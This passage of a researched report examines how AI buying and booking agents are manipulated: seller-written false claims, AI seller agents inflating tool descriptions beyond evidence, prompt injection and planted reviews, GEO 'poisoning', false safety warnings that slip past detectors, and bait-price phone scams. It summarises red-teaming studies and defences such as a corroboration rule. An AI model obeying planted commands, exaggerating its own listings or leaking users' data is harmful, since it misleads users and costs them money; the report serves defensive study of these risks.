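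Each customer wanted up to three items or services and one or two other features, such as parking or a background-checked crew. The researchers scored each purchase as U = V × F − P, where V is the value of having the whole request met, P is the price paid, and F is 1 if the business met every requirement and 0 if it didn't. They set V at twice the average price of the items. For a job with an average price of $100, an agent that paid a contractor $90 would score 110 if the contractor met every requirement and −90 if it didn't.

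To test manipulation, the researchers changed how some businesses described themselves. They list six strategies, one of which is an honest description used for comparison. The other five were:

- false credentials, such as awards and safety certificates
- false popularity, with invented reviews and customer numbers
- warnings about food poisoning or other dangers at competing businesses
- a basic instruction injection, which told agents to choose the business
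- a stronger injection, which added a false emergency and invented scandals about competitors

The models were those of 2025, and they differed widely:

| Model | False credentials and popularity | Instruction injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The stronger version took some payments from honest restaurants |
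| GPT-4o | Some increase in payments to the manipulator | All payments went to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Clear increase in payments to the manipulator | All payments went to the manipulator |
| Qwen3-14B | Made too few payments to judge | Made too few payments to judge |

The result for GPT-4.1 is uncertain. Bansal and colleagues group it with the resistant models, but a chart caption in Microsoft's online summary, *Magentic Marketplace*, describes it as significantly more vulnerable than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

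Claude's resistance here seems to conflict with its willingness to believe in a false skincare trial, but the two tests used different versions of Claude and different kinds of lies. The restaurants announced several awards at once in capital letters, and Chu and Hou found that Claude became suspicious of aggressive claims. The marketplace may therefore show that strong models can spot crude fraud, but it gives little evidence of whether they would catch a contractor who falsely mentions one plausible qualification.

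Every model that could complete purchases favored the first offer it received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time. In most tests, the models almost never accepted the third. GPT-4.1 was the least affected, accepting the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third contractor's 13% of the time. A seller's place in the search results mattered much less for the stronger models, so the advantage came from replying quickly.

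Accepting the first satisfactory offer does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but in a real market it could lead an agent to favour a fraudster who replies quickly because he makes promises without checking whether he can keep them. Premium Home Service's call centre allegedly promised appointments before it had found a contractor, while an honest plumber may need to finish a job before he can return a call.

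Longer lists of search results did not solve the problem. When the number of results rose from three to 100, customers' total score fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, and Claude often contacted ones that did not offer what the customer wanted. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have made its result worse.

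Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the marketplace on late-2026 models. The results show which weaknesses to test for but are a poor guide to how often a current booking agent would pay a manipulator.

### When every seller exaggerates

A claim helps a seller stand out, so it should lose value as competitors copy it. Chu and Hou tested this with one well-known skincare brand and nine invented ones. When a single invented brand claimed false clinical evidence, the well-known brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to 20%. When all nine did so, its share recovered to 94%, leaving the invented brands with almost no gain. But any invented brand that made no false claims while the others did received no recommendations.

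AI systems that write listings may reach this position without anyone telling them to deceive. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a market from real software tools that collect data from Amazon and Instagram, with ten tools competing on each platform. They first ran every tool on the same set of products or accounts to find out which of 360 questions each could answer.

A seller agent then managed each tool's description. It saw an example of its tool's actual output, its competitors' descriptions and how often buyers had chosen each tool. Its only goal was to get its tool chosen more often, and it had no instructions about honesty or exaggeration. The sellers could rewrite their descriptions 19 times. The buyers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were newer models than those in the other experiments, and each ran in its maker's coding agent. They saw only the descriptions.

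The descriptions from all five seller models came to promise more, including data that the tools usually failed to return. Tang and colleagues call this "toolflation". They separated claims that were only inaccurate from those that contradicted evidence the seller had seen, which are closer to lies. The final descriptions from four of the models averaged fewer than one contradicted claim, while those from Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 4.7 on Amazon and 3.3 on Instagram.

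Buyers coped with the milder exaggeration and sometimes did better than before, because longer lists of features helped them find a suitable tool. But when the sellers ran on Gemini, the descriptions became so similar that buyers chose whichever tool came first 61 to 79% of the time. On Amazon, the share of questions they could answer fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking at random. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%.

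This is the strongest evidence that better models alone won't solve the problem. The buyers were advanced models, but once the useless tools had copied the descriptions of good ones, even careful reading couldn't tell them apart. One added sentence asking Gemini's sellers to claim only what their tools returned made their exaggeration mild, but the business that writes a seller's instructions is also the one that profits from a false listing.

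The experiment removed some information that real customers have, such as prices, reviews and company names. Honest reviews might have exposed the useless tools, but reviews would offer less protection against a seller willing to buy favorable ones.

### From headphones to plumbers

The experiments on goods probably show which kinds of claims would help a dishonest plumber. Claims about credentials and popularity worked better than urgency in both the skincare and the headphone tests, and false claims of these two kinds also worked on the weaker models when they hired contractors. Such cues should matter most when the businesses are otherwise similar. An agent choosing among several locksmiths with similar ratings and no published prices would be in much the same position as one choosing within ABxLab's matched pairs.

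The price-equivalents are much harder to generalize. Buecheler and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test services. Chu and Hou repeated part of their study with cables and batteries, whose quality is easier to judge, and found similar effects of brand and product quality. They did not retest the false clinical claims. None of these studies tested credence goods, whose buyers may never learn whether a claim was true.

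Models also differ in how they weigh price against quality when buying a service. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models the same choices between real New York hotels. GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night, and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Five of the models chose the first hotel 88 to 100% of the time, regardless of what it offered. More capable models chose more consistently but differed in whether they favoured price or quality, so a cue's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another. Hotels are also easier to compare than plumbers, because their listings give a price, a star rating and a standard set of facilities.

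The biggest difference between the headphone test and hiring an emergency tradesperson is that the headphones' price was real. An agent that cared about price therefore limited how much more a seller could charge by adding a persuasive sentence. In an emergency trade, the advertised price may be only bait, like the £39 in the Somerset case, where a reputable firm would have charged up to £200. On GPT-4o, the strongest cue in the headphone test could offset a price difference of only about 22%, so an honest locksmith could hardly beat the £39 advert by describing her work well.

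## Planted reviews and pages that change an agent's choice

Besides its own listing, a dishonest business can use planted content, meaning reviews, posts or whole pages that an attacker puts on sites an agent will read. An agent has good reason to discount a locksmith's praise for herself, but the same praise in a forum post looks like a customer's opinion.

### Commands and false testimony

Planted content can be instruction injection, a command to an AI system such as "recommend this plumber and ignore the rest." It can also be false testimony, an invented reason for human and AI readers to prefer one business or avoid another, such as a made-up story about a plumber who left a gas leak behind.

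Companies that run agents often screen incoming text with a detector, usually a small model trained to recognise commands. Real customers rarely give a computer commands in a review, so a command stands out. The false gas-leak story contains no commands, and a true account of a leak, which the user would want the agent to read, could use exactly the same words. A detector can't tell the two apart without information about what happened at the house.

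In an early demonstration, *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) put up web pages for invented products and asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search engine, to recommend a camera. When an invented camera competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon, Bing recommended it in 34.0% of trials. After the researchers hid a command on its page, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

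Commands worked best on search engines. When models had to choose between plugins (add-on tools from outside companies), wildly exaggerated claims about a plugin or its rivals worked without any command. Nestaas and colleagues also noted that a seller could call a competitor's site unsafe. This kind of attack was new, because ordinary SEO offers few ways to lower a rival's ranking.

The researchers found that each seller gained by attacking, whatever the others did, but that sellers as a group lost recommendations as more of them attacked. The experiment did not test whether a search would find an attacker's page, because the researchers told the search engines to look on the researchers' own website. It also used products from early 2024, and Microsoft said it was adding protections.

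### How common planted commands are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 crawl of the public web for 3,963 phrases typical of instruction injection, then checked the matches. They confirmed 12,075 injected commands on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. Two further indexes of internet servers brought the total to 15,387 commands on 11,722 pages.

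Most of these commands were meant to protect a site's content, expose bots or disrupt programs that copy websites. Only 1,521 were meant to improve someone's reputation, including 1,040 that promoted a product or other content. Site operators wrote more than three-quarters of all the commands, and just 1.4% came from comments and similar user posts. About 70% of the commands were in parts of a page that browsers never display.

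The commands also rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of them on 13 models, asking each model to summarise the page containing each command in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text, which removes the clues that a command was hidden. In six cases, a model pointed out the command but still obeyed it.

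Commands written for a shopping agent work much better. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) planted them in the reviews and product details of a simulated shop. They tested two browser agents, each with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the attacks succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Some attacks made the agent buy something unwanted, while others exposed personal data or damaged a competing seller. Those aimed at the user worked about half the time, and the agent usually still completed the user's task, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything.

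The gap between 1.6% and these results has at least two likely causes. Wang and colleagues refined their commands in pilot tests on other models, whereas 54 stock templates account for 95% of the commands found on the web. Wang and colleagues' agents could also act on a command, while Khodayari and colleagues' models only had to write a summary.

The web search gives a minimum count because it could miss commands in unusual wording or other languages. It could not find false reviews at all, because they need not contain any telltale phrase.

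### The wristband that didn't exist

The best-known case of false testimony aimed at AI systems comes from China. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster, CCTV, covered firms that sell GEO in part of the 315 Gala, its annual consumer-rights show. At CCTV's request, an industry insider invented a fitness wristband, the Apollo-9, whose features included "quantum entanglement sensing", according to China Media Project's *AI Poisoning* (2026). He used Liqing, a GEO program sold openly online. It automatically published expert reviews, industry rankings and user feedback for the wristband, TechRepublic's *China Probe* reported.

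*Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reported that more than a dozen promotional articles were enough to get two mainstream AI models to recommend the Apollo-9 within hours. Three days later, several platforms were recommending it.

A chatbot that changes its answer within hours has probably found the articles through search, though news coverage often called the practice "poisoning" the models' training data. Lian Yunbo of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute, drew the same distinction in *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an investigation by the Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报). He explained that when many apparent sources repeat a neatly formatted claim, a model can easily turn it into an answer that looks like consensus.

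GEO services cost between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765) for three months, according to China Media Project. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform, though that was a sales pitch. ByteDance said the services did not affect its chatbot, Doubao. Alibaba said they did not affect the "core reasoning capability" of its model, Qwen, which leaves open whether Qwen had processed the false articles.

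In June the Beijing Youth Daily found that the business had never stopped, that publicity from the exposé had made more people aware of it, and that providers had given their services blander names, such as "source management". In October, Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small provider 50,000 yuan for mass-producing false rankings, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). The fine was about one and a half times the price of the most expensive three-month package.

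China now also has voluntary GEO standards covering contracts, pricing and manipulation (Pentzek, 2026, *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal*). The AI company DeepSeek has announced that its new search service filters out GEO manipulation, but 寻空 (2026) cautioned in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that the filter may not recognise every case.

### How often a fake brand gets through

CCTV's demonstration involved one product and two models. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, cite it as the basis for FORGE, a test that covers 225 real products and services in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants in Shenzhen. For each one, they wrote a customer's question, ran a live search and saved ten of the resulting pages. They then edited some of the saved pages, replacing the most prominent real brand with an invented one and leaving the rest unchanged. They counted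 a model as fooled if the invented brand appeared in its answer.

When the top three pages were altered, the 12 models were fooled 42.7% of the time on average, with rates from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the most vulnerable model. Larger models were not reliably safer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was fooled about three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash. A smaller test in English gave broadly similar results.

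Altering only the top-ranked page fooled the six open-weights models, whose files anyone can download, between 2% and 27% of the time. When the altered page ranked anywhere from second to tenth, it fooled them 1% to 4% of the time. These one-page tests covered only phones, computers, home appliances and electronic accessories, which were the hardest categories to manipulate.

Models were fooled much more often about local businesses. With three pages altered, the average rate was 22.8% for phones and computers, 60.6% for personal services and 81.7% for restaurants. Luo and Chen traced the difference to what the models had learned in training. They asked the models for recommendations without any web pages, and found that models were fooled less in categories where their answers tended to name the same real brands. A model's training data includes a great deal about Apple and Samsung, but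 probably nothing about the locksmiths in a particular suburb. FORGE did not test emergency trades such as locksmiths, but they seem likely to be among the more vulnerable categories.

Some details of FORGE make the results look worse than they would be for a booking agent. A brand counted even if it came fifth in a list, but an agent usually hires only one firm. The invented brand took first place in 5% to 53% of answers, depending on the model. The main test also removed a real brand from a genuine page, which someone posting a comment can't do. Adding a promotional paragraph while leaving the real brands in place was the weakest method on average. Writing an entire false page, which is closer to what Liqing did, was the strongest for 11 of the 12 models.

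An attacker still has to get such a page to the top of the results. That may not be very hard, since 52.4% of the top-ranked pages were on forums, blogs and other sites where anyone with an account can publish.

Some models also supported the invented brand with made-up praise from online communities, which appeared nowhere in the altered pages. A user who read the agent's reasons would therefore see a stronger case for the brand than the attacker had made.

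### False safety warnings

A false review can also turn an agent against honest competitors. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten travel services, including taxi drivers, diving centres and jeep tours. They wrote 50 customer questions for each service and gave the model one long page of reviews and listings with every question. The attacker had written a quarter of the reviews. An attack succeeded if the model named the attacker's invented company as its main or only recommendation.

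The main attack was a false warning that the established companies were dangerous, followed by a recommendation of the invented one. The researchers compared it with commands, complaints of unethical conduct and simple praise. They also measured how many planted texts got past two detectors, ProtectAI's classifier and Lakera Guard.

| What the attacker planted | Success with no detector | Behind ProtectAI | Behind Lakera Guard |
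|---|---|---|---|
| False safety warnings | 60.4% | 60.4% | 47.1% |
| Commands | 66.0% | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| False complaints of misconduct | 8.2% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Praise for the invented company only | 6.8% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Nothing | 0.7% | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The top three rows come from four models and the bottom two rows come from three, so small differences between them mean little. Without a detector, commands worked slightly better than safety warnings. ProtectAI let through every warning but only 54% of the commands, while Lakera let through 78% of the warnings and 16% of the commands. Lakera also blocked 8% of genuine reviews.

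Zendel and colleagues estimated how often the attack would succeed against each detector by multiplying its success rate by the share of texts that passed the detector. This may make the detectors look more effective than they are, because an attacker doesn't need every review to get through. In a test of one service on two models, four planted warnings on a page of 120 reviews succeeded 74% of the time, and 32 succeeded 78% of the time. False upvotes made little difference.

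The warnings worked mainly by leading the models to rule out the honest companies as unsafe, which left the attacker's. This happened in 97% to 99% of the successful attacks on four models, and in 70% to 75% on the other two. These shares are approximate because an AI judge labeled the attacks, and a person who checked a sample agreed with its labels only moderately.

Zendel and colleagues concluded that the attack exploits a model's training to avoid harm. That fits the failure of the misconduct complaints, which also attacked the honest companies. But safety warnings were not the only testimony that worked:

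| Model | Comparison of service | Safety warning | Endorsement by an official body |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% | 83.7% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5% | 74.9% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 85.5% | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.6% | 53.7% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 73.5% | 86.5% | 90.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.3% | 22.5% | 4.0% |

On four of the six models, a false customer review describing specific advantages of the invented company did more damage than a safety warning. (The rows for DeepSeek R1 and Llama match in two columns, which may be a copying error.) Only Claude fits the harm-avoidance explanation neatly, since it resisted the other false reviews but was more open to warnings about danger. Almost any specific, relevant reason seems to have been enough to sway the rest. Sellers exploit the same weakness with cues in their own listings.

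The researchers then tested four browser agents on a live page that listed only invented companies. Each agent faced each attack 20 times. Microsoft Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's company every time after reading the safety warnings, but only 20% of the time after reading commands. Perplexity's Comet chose it in 60% of trials with warnings, and OpenAI's Codex browser did so in 20%. Neither chose it after reading commands. Brave's assistant chose it every time under both attacks. The agents made recommendations but did not book anything.

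### Getting the false review in front of the agent

Most of these experiments began with the planted text already in the model's context. On the open web, an agent first has to find it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, separated the two steps. If E means that the planted text reaches the agent and M means that the agent's report mentions the attacker's product, then:

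Pr(M) = Pr(E) × Pr(M given E)

The researchers tested three deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a report with citations, on 176 questions across 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software and roadside assistance. They chose a page that each agent often retrieved for a topic and added about 13 words promoting something invented. They made the change as the page passed from the search engine to the agent, so nothing false appeared online.

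Running many searches gave the agents limited protection because different searches kept returning the same forum threads. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a product comparison.

Zendel and colleagues also tested retrieval for two services, each with a collection of nine or ten review pages, two of which contained planted warnings. They searched each collection by keyword and by meaning, and each method passed one, three or five pages to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

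| Test | Planted text reached the model | Attack worked once it did | Attack worked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM (Zhang and colleagues) | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |
| Keywords, one page (Zendel and colleagues) | 59% | 61.8% | 30% |
| Keywords, three pages | 89% | 66.0% | 57% |
| Keywords, five pages | 98% | 51.4% | 50% |
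| Meaning, one page | 1% | Too few cases | 1% |
| Meaning, three pages | 5% | 20.0% | 1% |
| Meaning, five pages | 70% | 49.0% | 31% |

The two studies use different measures of success, since Zhang and colleagues required only a mention. Zendel and colleagues also averaged each column over two services, so the figures in their rows don't multiply exactly. Still, the chance that planted text reaches the model varies far more than the text's effect once it gets there. The same attack on the same model succeeded between 1% and 57% of the time, depending on the search method and how many pages it returned.

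None of these percentages applies directly to a live search engine. About a fifth of Zendel and colleagues' pages contained planted reviews, a far higher share than an agent would find on the web. But an attacker can target pages that already rank well. An agent that opens a popular company's map listing will often read the reviews, so an attacker who plants a false warning there doesn't have to get a new page to rank.

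The subject of the planted text also matters. Once the text had reached them, Zhang and colleagues' three agents mentioned an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers did not attack commercial systems, because that would have meant publishing false content. However, they found that 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations came from sites such as Reddit and YouTube, compared with 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's.

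### Filters and the corroboration rule

The simplest defence is to ignore sites where anyone can post. When Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them, the average quality score of one agent's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They warned that the score might not reflect the loss of first-hand accounts. That loss could be serious for a booking agent, since customer reviews may be the only independent information about a local plumber. The researchers also tried software that looks for unnatural text, but the planted passages were more fluent than the genuine posts.

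Luo and Chen tested four defences in FORGE:

- Telling models to be wary of unfamiliar brands and to give more weight to claims that several sources supported raised the fooled rate by 10.5 percentage points on average.
- Accepting only brands that the model could have named without the web pages removed 95% of the fakes, but also about two-thirds of the legitimate recommendations.
- Accepting only brands that appeared in at least four of the ten pages removed 90% of the fakes and 63% of the legitimate recommendations.
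- Moving professionally edited pages to the top and user posts to the bottom lowered the fooled rate from 50.4% to 42.1% on the open-weights models.

Both of the strict filters would be especially hard on small local firms, which few models know and few pages mention.

Zendel and colleagues had much better results with a corroboration rule, which requires an agent to find independent support for a claim before acting on it. They told the agent to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a small minority of sources made it, or if the accounts making it were suspiciously alike in wording, timing or structure. The agent could mention an unverified claim but could not reject a company because of it.

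They tested the rule on three models and three services, collecting 450 answers. The attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained the most vulnerable, at 8.7%, while Grok 4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to about 1%. The models still mentioned the false hazard in 98.4% of answers, but they rejected an honest company because of it in only 4.0%, down from 90.9%.

Luo and Chen's warning also told models to look for agreement between sources, yet it made matters worse, possibly because three of their pages promoted the same fake brand and so the attacker's own pages agreed with each other. Zendel and colleagues' rule was also more specific, since it listed signs of coordinated reviews and ruled out one particular decision. Nobody appears to have tested both instructions on the same pages.

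An attacker who knew about the rule could post the warning from more accounts, on more sites and in more varied language. Zendel and colleagues did not test this. Language models make varied wording easy to produce, and fraudsters can already buy reviews from real people. The rule as tested covers only safety claims, so it does not directly protect against false endorsements or comparisons of service.

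The rule could also harm users when a warning is true. The first diver to report contaminated air at a diving centre has no one to back her up, so under the rule an agent could still book that centre for someone else. A person who reads the agent's answer would probably see the warning and could decide for themselves, but they lose that chance if the agent books without showing its reasons. Zendel and colleagues did not measure how often the rule would lead an agent to disregard a real hazard.

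### Evidence of real losses

The experiments show that planted testimony can change an agent's choice, and there is good evidence that people are trying it outside the laboratory. CCTV found providers with paying clients. After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, moderators of online forums about medical supplements said they were already dealing with such attacks. The researchers then simulated one with 460 questions about supplements, and 10% of the reports mentioned a compound that doesn't exist.

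There is much less evidence that anyone has lost money. The Apollo-9 was a demonstration, and nobody could have bought one. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who published a false article ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots repeated the claim in less than 24 hours. This shows how easily a live system can pick up a lie, but no customer was involved.

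The summary in OECD's *AI Data Poisoning via GEO Manipulates Recommendations and Misleads Consumers in China* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes misled consumers but doesn't give the number of victims or the amount lost. The Beijing Youth Daily briefly mentions false reviews that influenced purchases of coffee machines, which may be the closest any of this coverage comes to describing a real victim.

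The competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) explain in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that Chinese regulators can punish a firm for false rankings without proving that an AI system cited them or that they deceived a buyer. A fine is therefore not evidence that either happened.

Cases involving planted phone numbers, by contrast, have named victims and known losses, probably because an unauthorised card charge is easy to notice. Someone whose agent picks the second-best plumber because of a fake review may still get a working tap and never learn that the review changed the choice. A company that runs a booking agent could look for such cases by rerunning past bookings without the reviews that a platform later deleted as fake, and checking whether the agent still chooses the same business. No company appears to have published such a check.

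## When the agent makes the phone call

Once an agent has a shortlist of locksmiths, someone has to call them. Scammers designed the bait price to work on a worried person over the phone. An AI caller disrupts some parts of the scam but not others, and one that looks for the lowest quote can make the scam more effective.

### The scam, stage by stage

The scam relies first on the customer's hurry. An agent can patiently wait on hold, call several firms and ask each one the same questions, but the user is still standing outside. If the user wants somebody within the hour, that deadline becomes part of the agent's instructions. A firm that falsely promises a technician in 20 minutes will then beat an honest one that says 50, without the dispatcher having to frighten anybody.

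When a firm quotes a price, Google's caller can accept only what the user's brief allows, so a cautious user might add a price limit. But the limit favours firms that quote a low bait price. With a limit of £100, the firm that advertised £39 in the Somerset case gets the job, and the agent may reject the reputable firm that would have charged up to £200.

Asking about the final bill would be more useful. Few people locked out at night would think to ask about every extra charge, but an agent could do it on every call and then ask for the most the job could cost. A dishonest dispatcher can still lie, but a quoted maximum is easier to prove false later than a vague "from £39", especially if there is a recording.

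Neither an agent nor a person phoning from a doorstep can see the business's shopfront, but the person may have local knowledge that the agent lacks. Someone who has lived in a town for ten years may know that there has never been a locksmith at the listed address.

Calling several firms for quotes also spreads the user's details. A locksmith needs an address to come to, and a lead generator can sell that address whether or not the user hires anyone. An agent that calls five firms might give all of them the address and tell them that the occupant is locked out. *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* (Chen, 2026) reports that Google's Call for Me feature won't share health information. A home address is harder to withhold because the firm that gets the job needs it. The agent could give the other firms only the district, which is enough for a quote.

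When the worker arrives, the user has to deal with someone neither they nor the agent has met. The user may not know exactly what the firm promised, because the agent made the call. If the worker says that £39 was only the call-out charge, the user has to search the transcript for what the firm said about the price while the worker waits.

The agent can also help by finding a replacement quickly. The worker can overcharge because replacing him takes time, but an agent that has just called five firms may already have someone else lined up. If the next-best locksmith is still free and 20 minutes away, the user can send the first one home and wait only 20 minutes for the second. This only works before the drilling starts, and the products on sale don't seem to offer it.

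### Why more quotes can mean more fraud

The usual advice to get several quotes can backfire. The following illustration uses US locksmith data from 2014–2015, so the percentages are not estimates of what an agent would meet today. In Google's records for that period, 11.1% of the locksmith results that people saw were fake, as were 42.7% of the locksmith listings on the map.

Suppose that a share *p* of the listings an agent meets are fake, that each call is independent of the others, and that a fake always quotes less than an honest firm. An agent that takes the lowest of *n* quotes then avoids a fake only if every firm it rings is honest:

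Pr(agent hires a fake) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 11.1% of firms are fake, the chance that three firms are all honest is 0.889 × 0.889 × 0.889, or 70.3%, so the agent hires a fake the other 29.7% of the time. The table compares this rate with that of an agent that takes the middle quote instead.

| Quotes | 11.1% fake, takes lowest | 11.1% fake, takes middle | 42.7% fake, takes lowest | 42.7% fake, takes middle |
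|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 11.1% | 11.1% | 42.7% | 42.7% |
| Three | 29.7% | 3.4% | 81.2% | 39.1% |
| Five | 44.5% | 1.2% | 93.8% | 36.5% |

With the same listings, an agent's risk of hiring a fake after five calls is 44.5% or 1.2%, depending only on how it chooses among the quotes. An agent that picked a quote at random would hire a fake 11.1% of the time however many calls it made, so choosing by price causes the whole increase from 11.1% to 44.5%. The arithmetic is the same for a person who shops around, but an agent can make the extra calls more easily.

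Choosing the middle quote works because fakes always quote the lowest prices, so at least three of the five firms must be fake before one of them is in the middle. If more than half the listings are fake, as in West Harrison, extra calls make this rule worse too. Choosing the middle quote also costs the user more than choosing the lowest when every firm is honest. Scammers could easily get around the rule once they learn that agents distrust the cheapest offer. A bait price doesn't commit them to anything, so they could just as well quote £120 as £39.

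Assuming that calls are independent probably overstates the risk, because fakes cluster. If 55.5% of listings were fake in one area out of five and none were fake in the other four, the average would still be 11.1%, but an agent that takes the lowest of five quotes would hire a fake in only 19.7% of cases overall. In the affected area, it would hire a fake in 98% of cases.

Unanswered calls have the opposite effect. *Invoca packages AI agents as Google bills missed LSA calls* (Rijo, 2026) reports July 2026 data from the call-software company Invoca showing that only 52% of calls to home-services firms reach a person. Suppose honest locksmiths answer at that rate and fakes always answer because they use call centres. Fakes then make up 19.4% of the firms that pick up, instead of 11.1%. An agent that kept dialling until it had five quotes, then took the lowest, would hire a fake 65.9% of the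 time. Invoca sells a remedy for missed calls and its figure covers many trades, so the 65.9% is only as reliable as the assumed answer rates. But calling until it has five quotes does make an agent favour firms that always answer.

Some fake listings belong to lead generators who send a competent worker, and some real firms use bait prices. Counting the fake listings hired, as in the example, therefore doesn't measure how many customers are cheated, and no data exist to correct for the difference.

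### What the caller seems to know

Sellers on the phone adjust their price to the person calling. In *Repairing the Damage* (2017), Busse and colleagues had callers ask many car repair shops for a quote. Some callers appeared to know the market price, some appeared to have no idea, and some mentioned a price that was too high. Shops gave higher quotes to callers who mentioned the high price. Women who seemed uninformed got higher quotes than men who seemed uninformed, but the difference disappeared when callers mentioned any expected price. Shops were more likely to agree to a lower price when a woman asked for one.

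An agent should therefore avoid repeating an inflated price it found online, since the shop may take it as permission to charge that much. An agent with no price in mind might get different quotes depending on whether its synthetic voice sounds male or female. If shops treat the agent as they treated the human callers, the operator could remove that difference by having it mention a realistic price on every call.

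The experiment measured quotes, though, and a bait-price scammer doesn't intend to honour his. Knowing the market price should help against an ordinary garage that charges what it thinks the customer will accept. It won't make a dispatcher who plans to add £500 at the door quote honestly, and mentioning it may only show him how low his false quote needs to be. In Germany, Kerschbamer and colleagues studied what shops finally charged and found that a customer's correct guess about the fault didn't reduce the bill.

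Unlike any of these people, Google's caller says at the start that it is an automated system, as *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (Faisal, 2026) notes. An honest locksmith might conclude that the customer is comparing prices and quote a lower one, or might decide that the call is unlikely to lead to a job and hang up. A scammer might also conclude that the customer is comparing prices, and lower the quote he uses as bait.

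The announcement may also let a firm infer something about the user's finances. A firm that recognised a call from Call for Me could guess that the customer had a new Pixel phone and a paid subscription. It could infer less from a call made through Gemini's Tasks, which is now free.

The notice that the line is recorded should make a dispatcher more careful, but a careful dispatcher can still mislead the caller. For example, "prices start at £39" is true of a firm that once charged somebody £39.

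Nobody appears to have published a test of whether businesses quote AI callers different prices. It would be simple to run. Researchers could repeat the garage experiment with the same script and the same sort of shops, and choose at random whether a person or an AI that identifies itself as one makes each call. For locksmiths, they would also need to hire the firms and pay the bills, which would take longer and cost more.

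AI systems may soon answer many of these calls too. In October 2026, Invoca launched voice agents that take calls for plumbers and heating firms and book the job, although it has published no results. Honest firms have a new reason to buy such a product. Since 1 October, Google has charged businesses that use its Local Services Ads (pay-per-lead adverts for local trades) for some unanswered calls in business hours, if the caller stays on the line for more than 20 seconds. People often hang up before then, but an agent stays on the line. If Google applies the charge to AI callers, an agent that rings ten firms and hires one could leave several honest firms paying for calls that brought them no work.

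### Agents against dishonest sellers

Researchers have tested calling agents mostly for competence. *VoiceAgentEval* (2025) tests these agents in conversations with simulated customers built from real business data, and scores their dialogue and voice. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company, uses an agent that calls a number and reports the answer to the user. *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (2025) reports that this agent raised an average score for correct information, procedure and understanding of the user from 57 to 80. An agent that accurately passed on a false quote could score well on that measure.

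In *Aegis* (2026), attackers call AI agents at a simulated bank call centre, an IT support desk and a dispatch service. No published test seems to cover the reverse case, in which an AI agent calls a business that lies to it. The nearest evidence comes from agents that negotiate in writing.

*ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) gave an assistant a task, such as planning a trip, and access to an invented user's emails, calendar and bank records. The assistant then dealt with a service provider's agent, which slipped harmful requests into an otherwise normal conversation. Sometimes the agent asked for private information. At other times it tried to sell the user unwanted extras, or to get the assistant to cancel an appointment or send a damaging email. In one case, the provider's agent answered a request for a family home within budget by adding premium property management and luxury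 travel services.

| Model, planning a trip | Gave away private details | Took the harmful action or accepted the extras |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 55% |
| Grok 3 | 68% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 4% |
| o3-mini | 53% | 18% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 33% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 19% |

Claude Sonnet 4 almost never let the provider change the plan but gave away private details more than half the time, so caution about money doesn't seem to ensure caution about information. Haiku's low figures are less impressive than they look because it completed only about two-thirds of each plan. GPT-5 accepted unwanted extras in 48% to 66% of attempts, depending on whether it was arranging travel, property or insurance.

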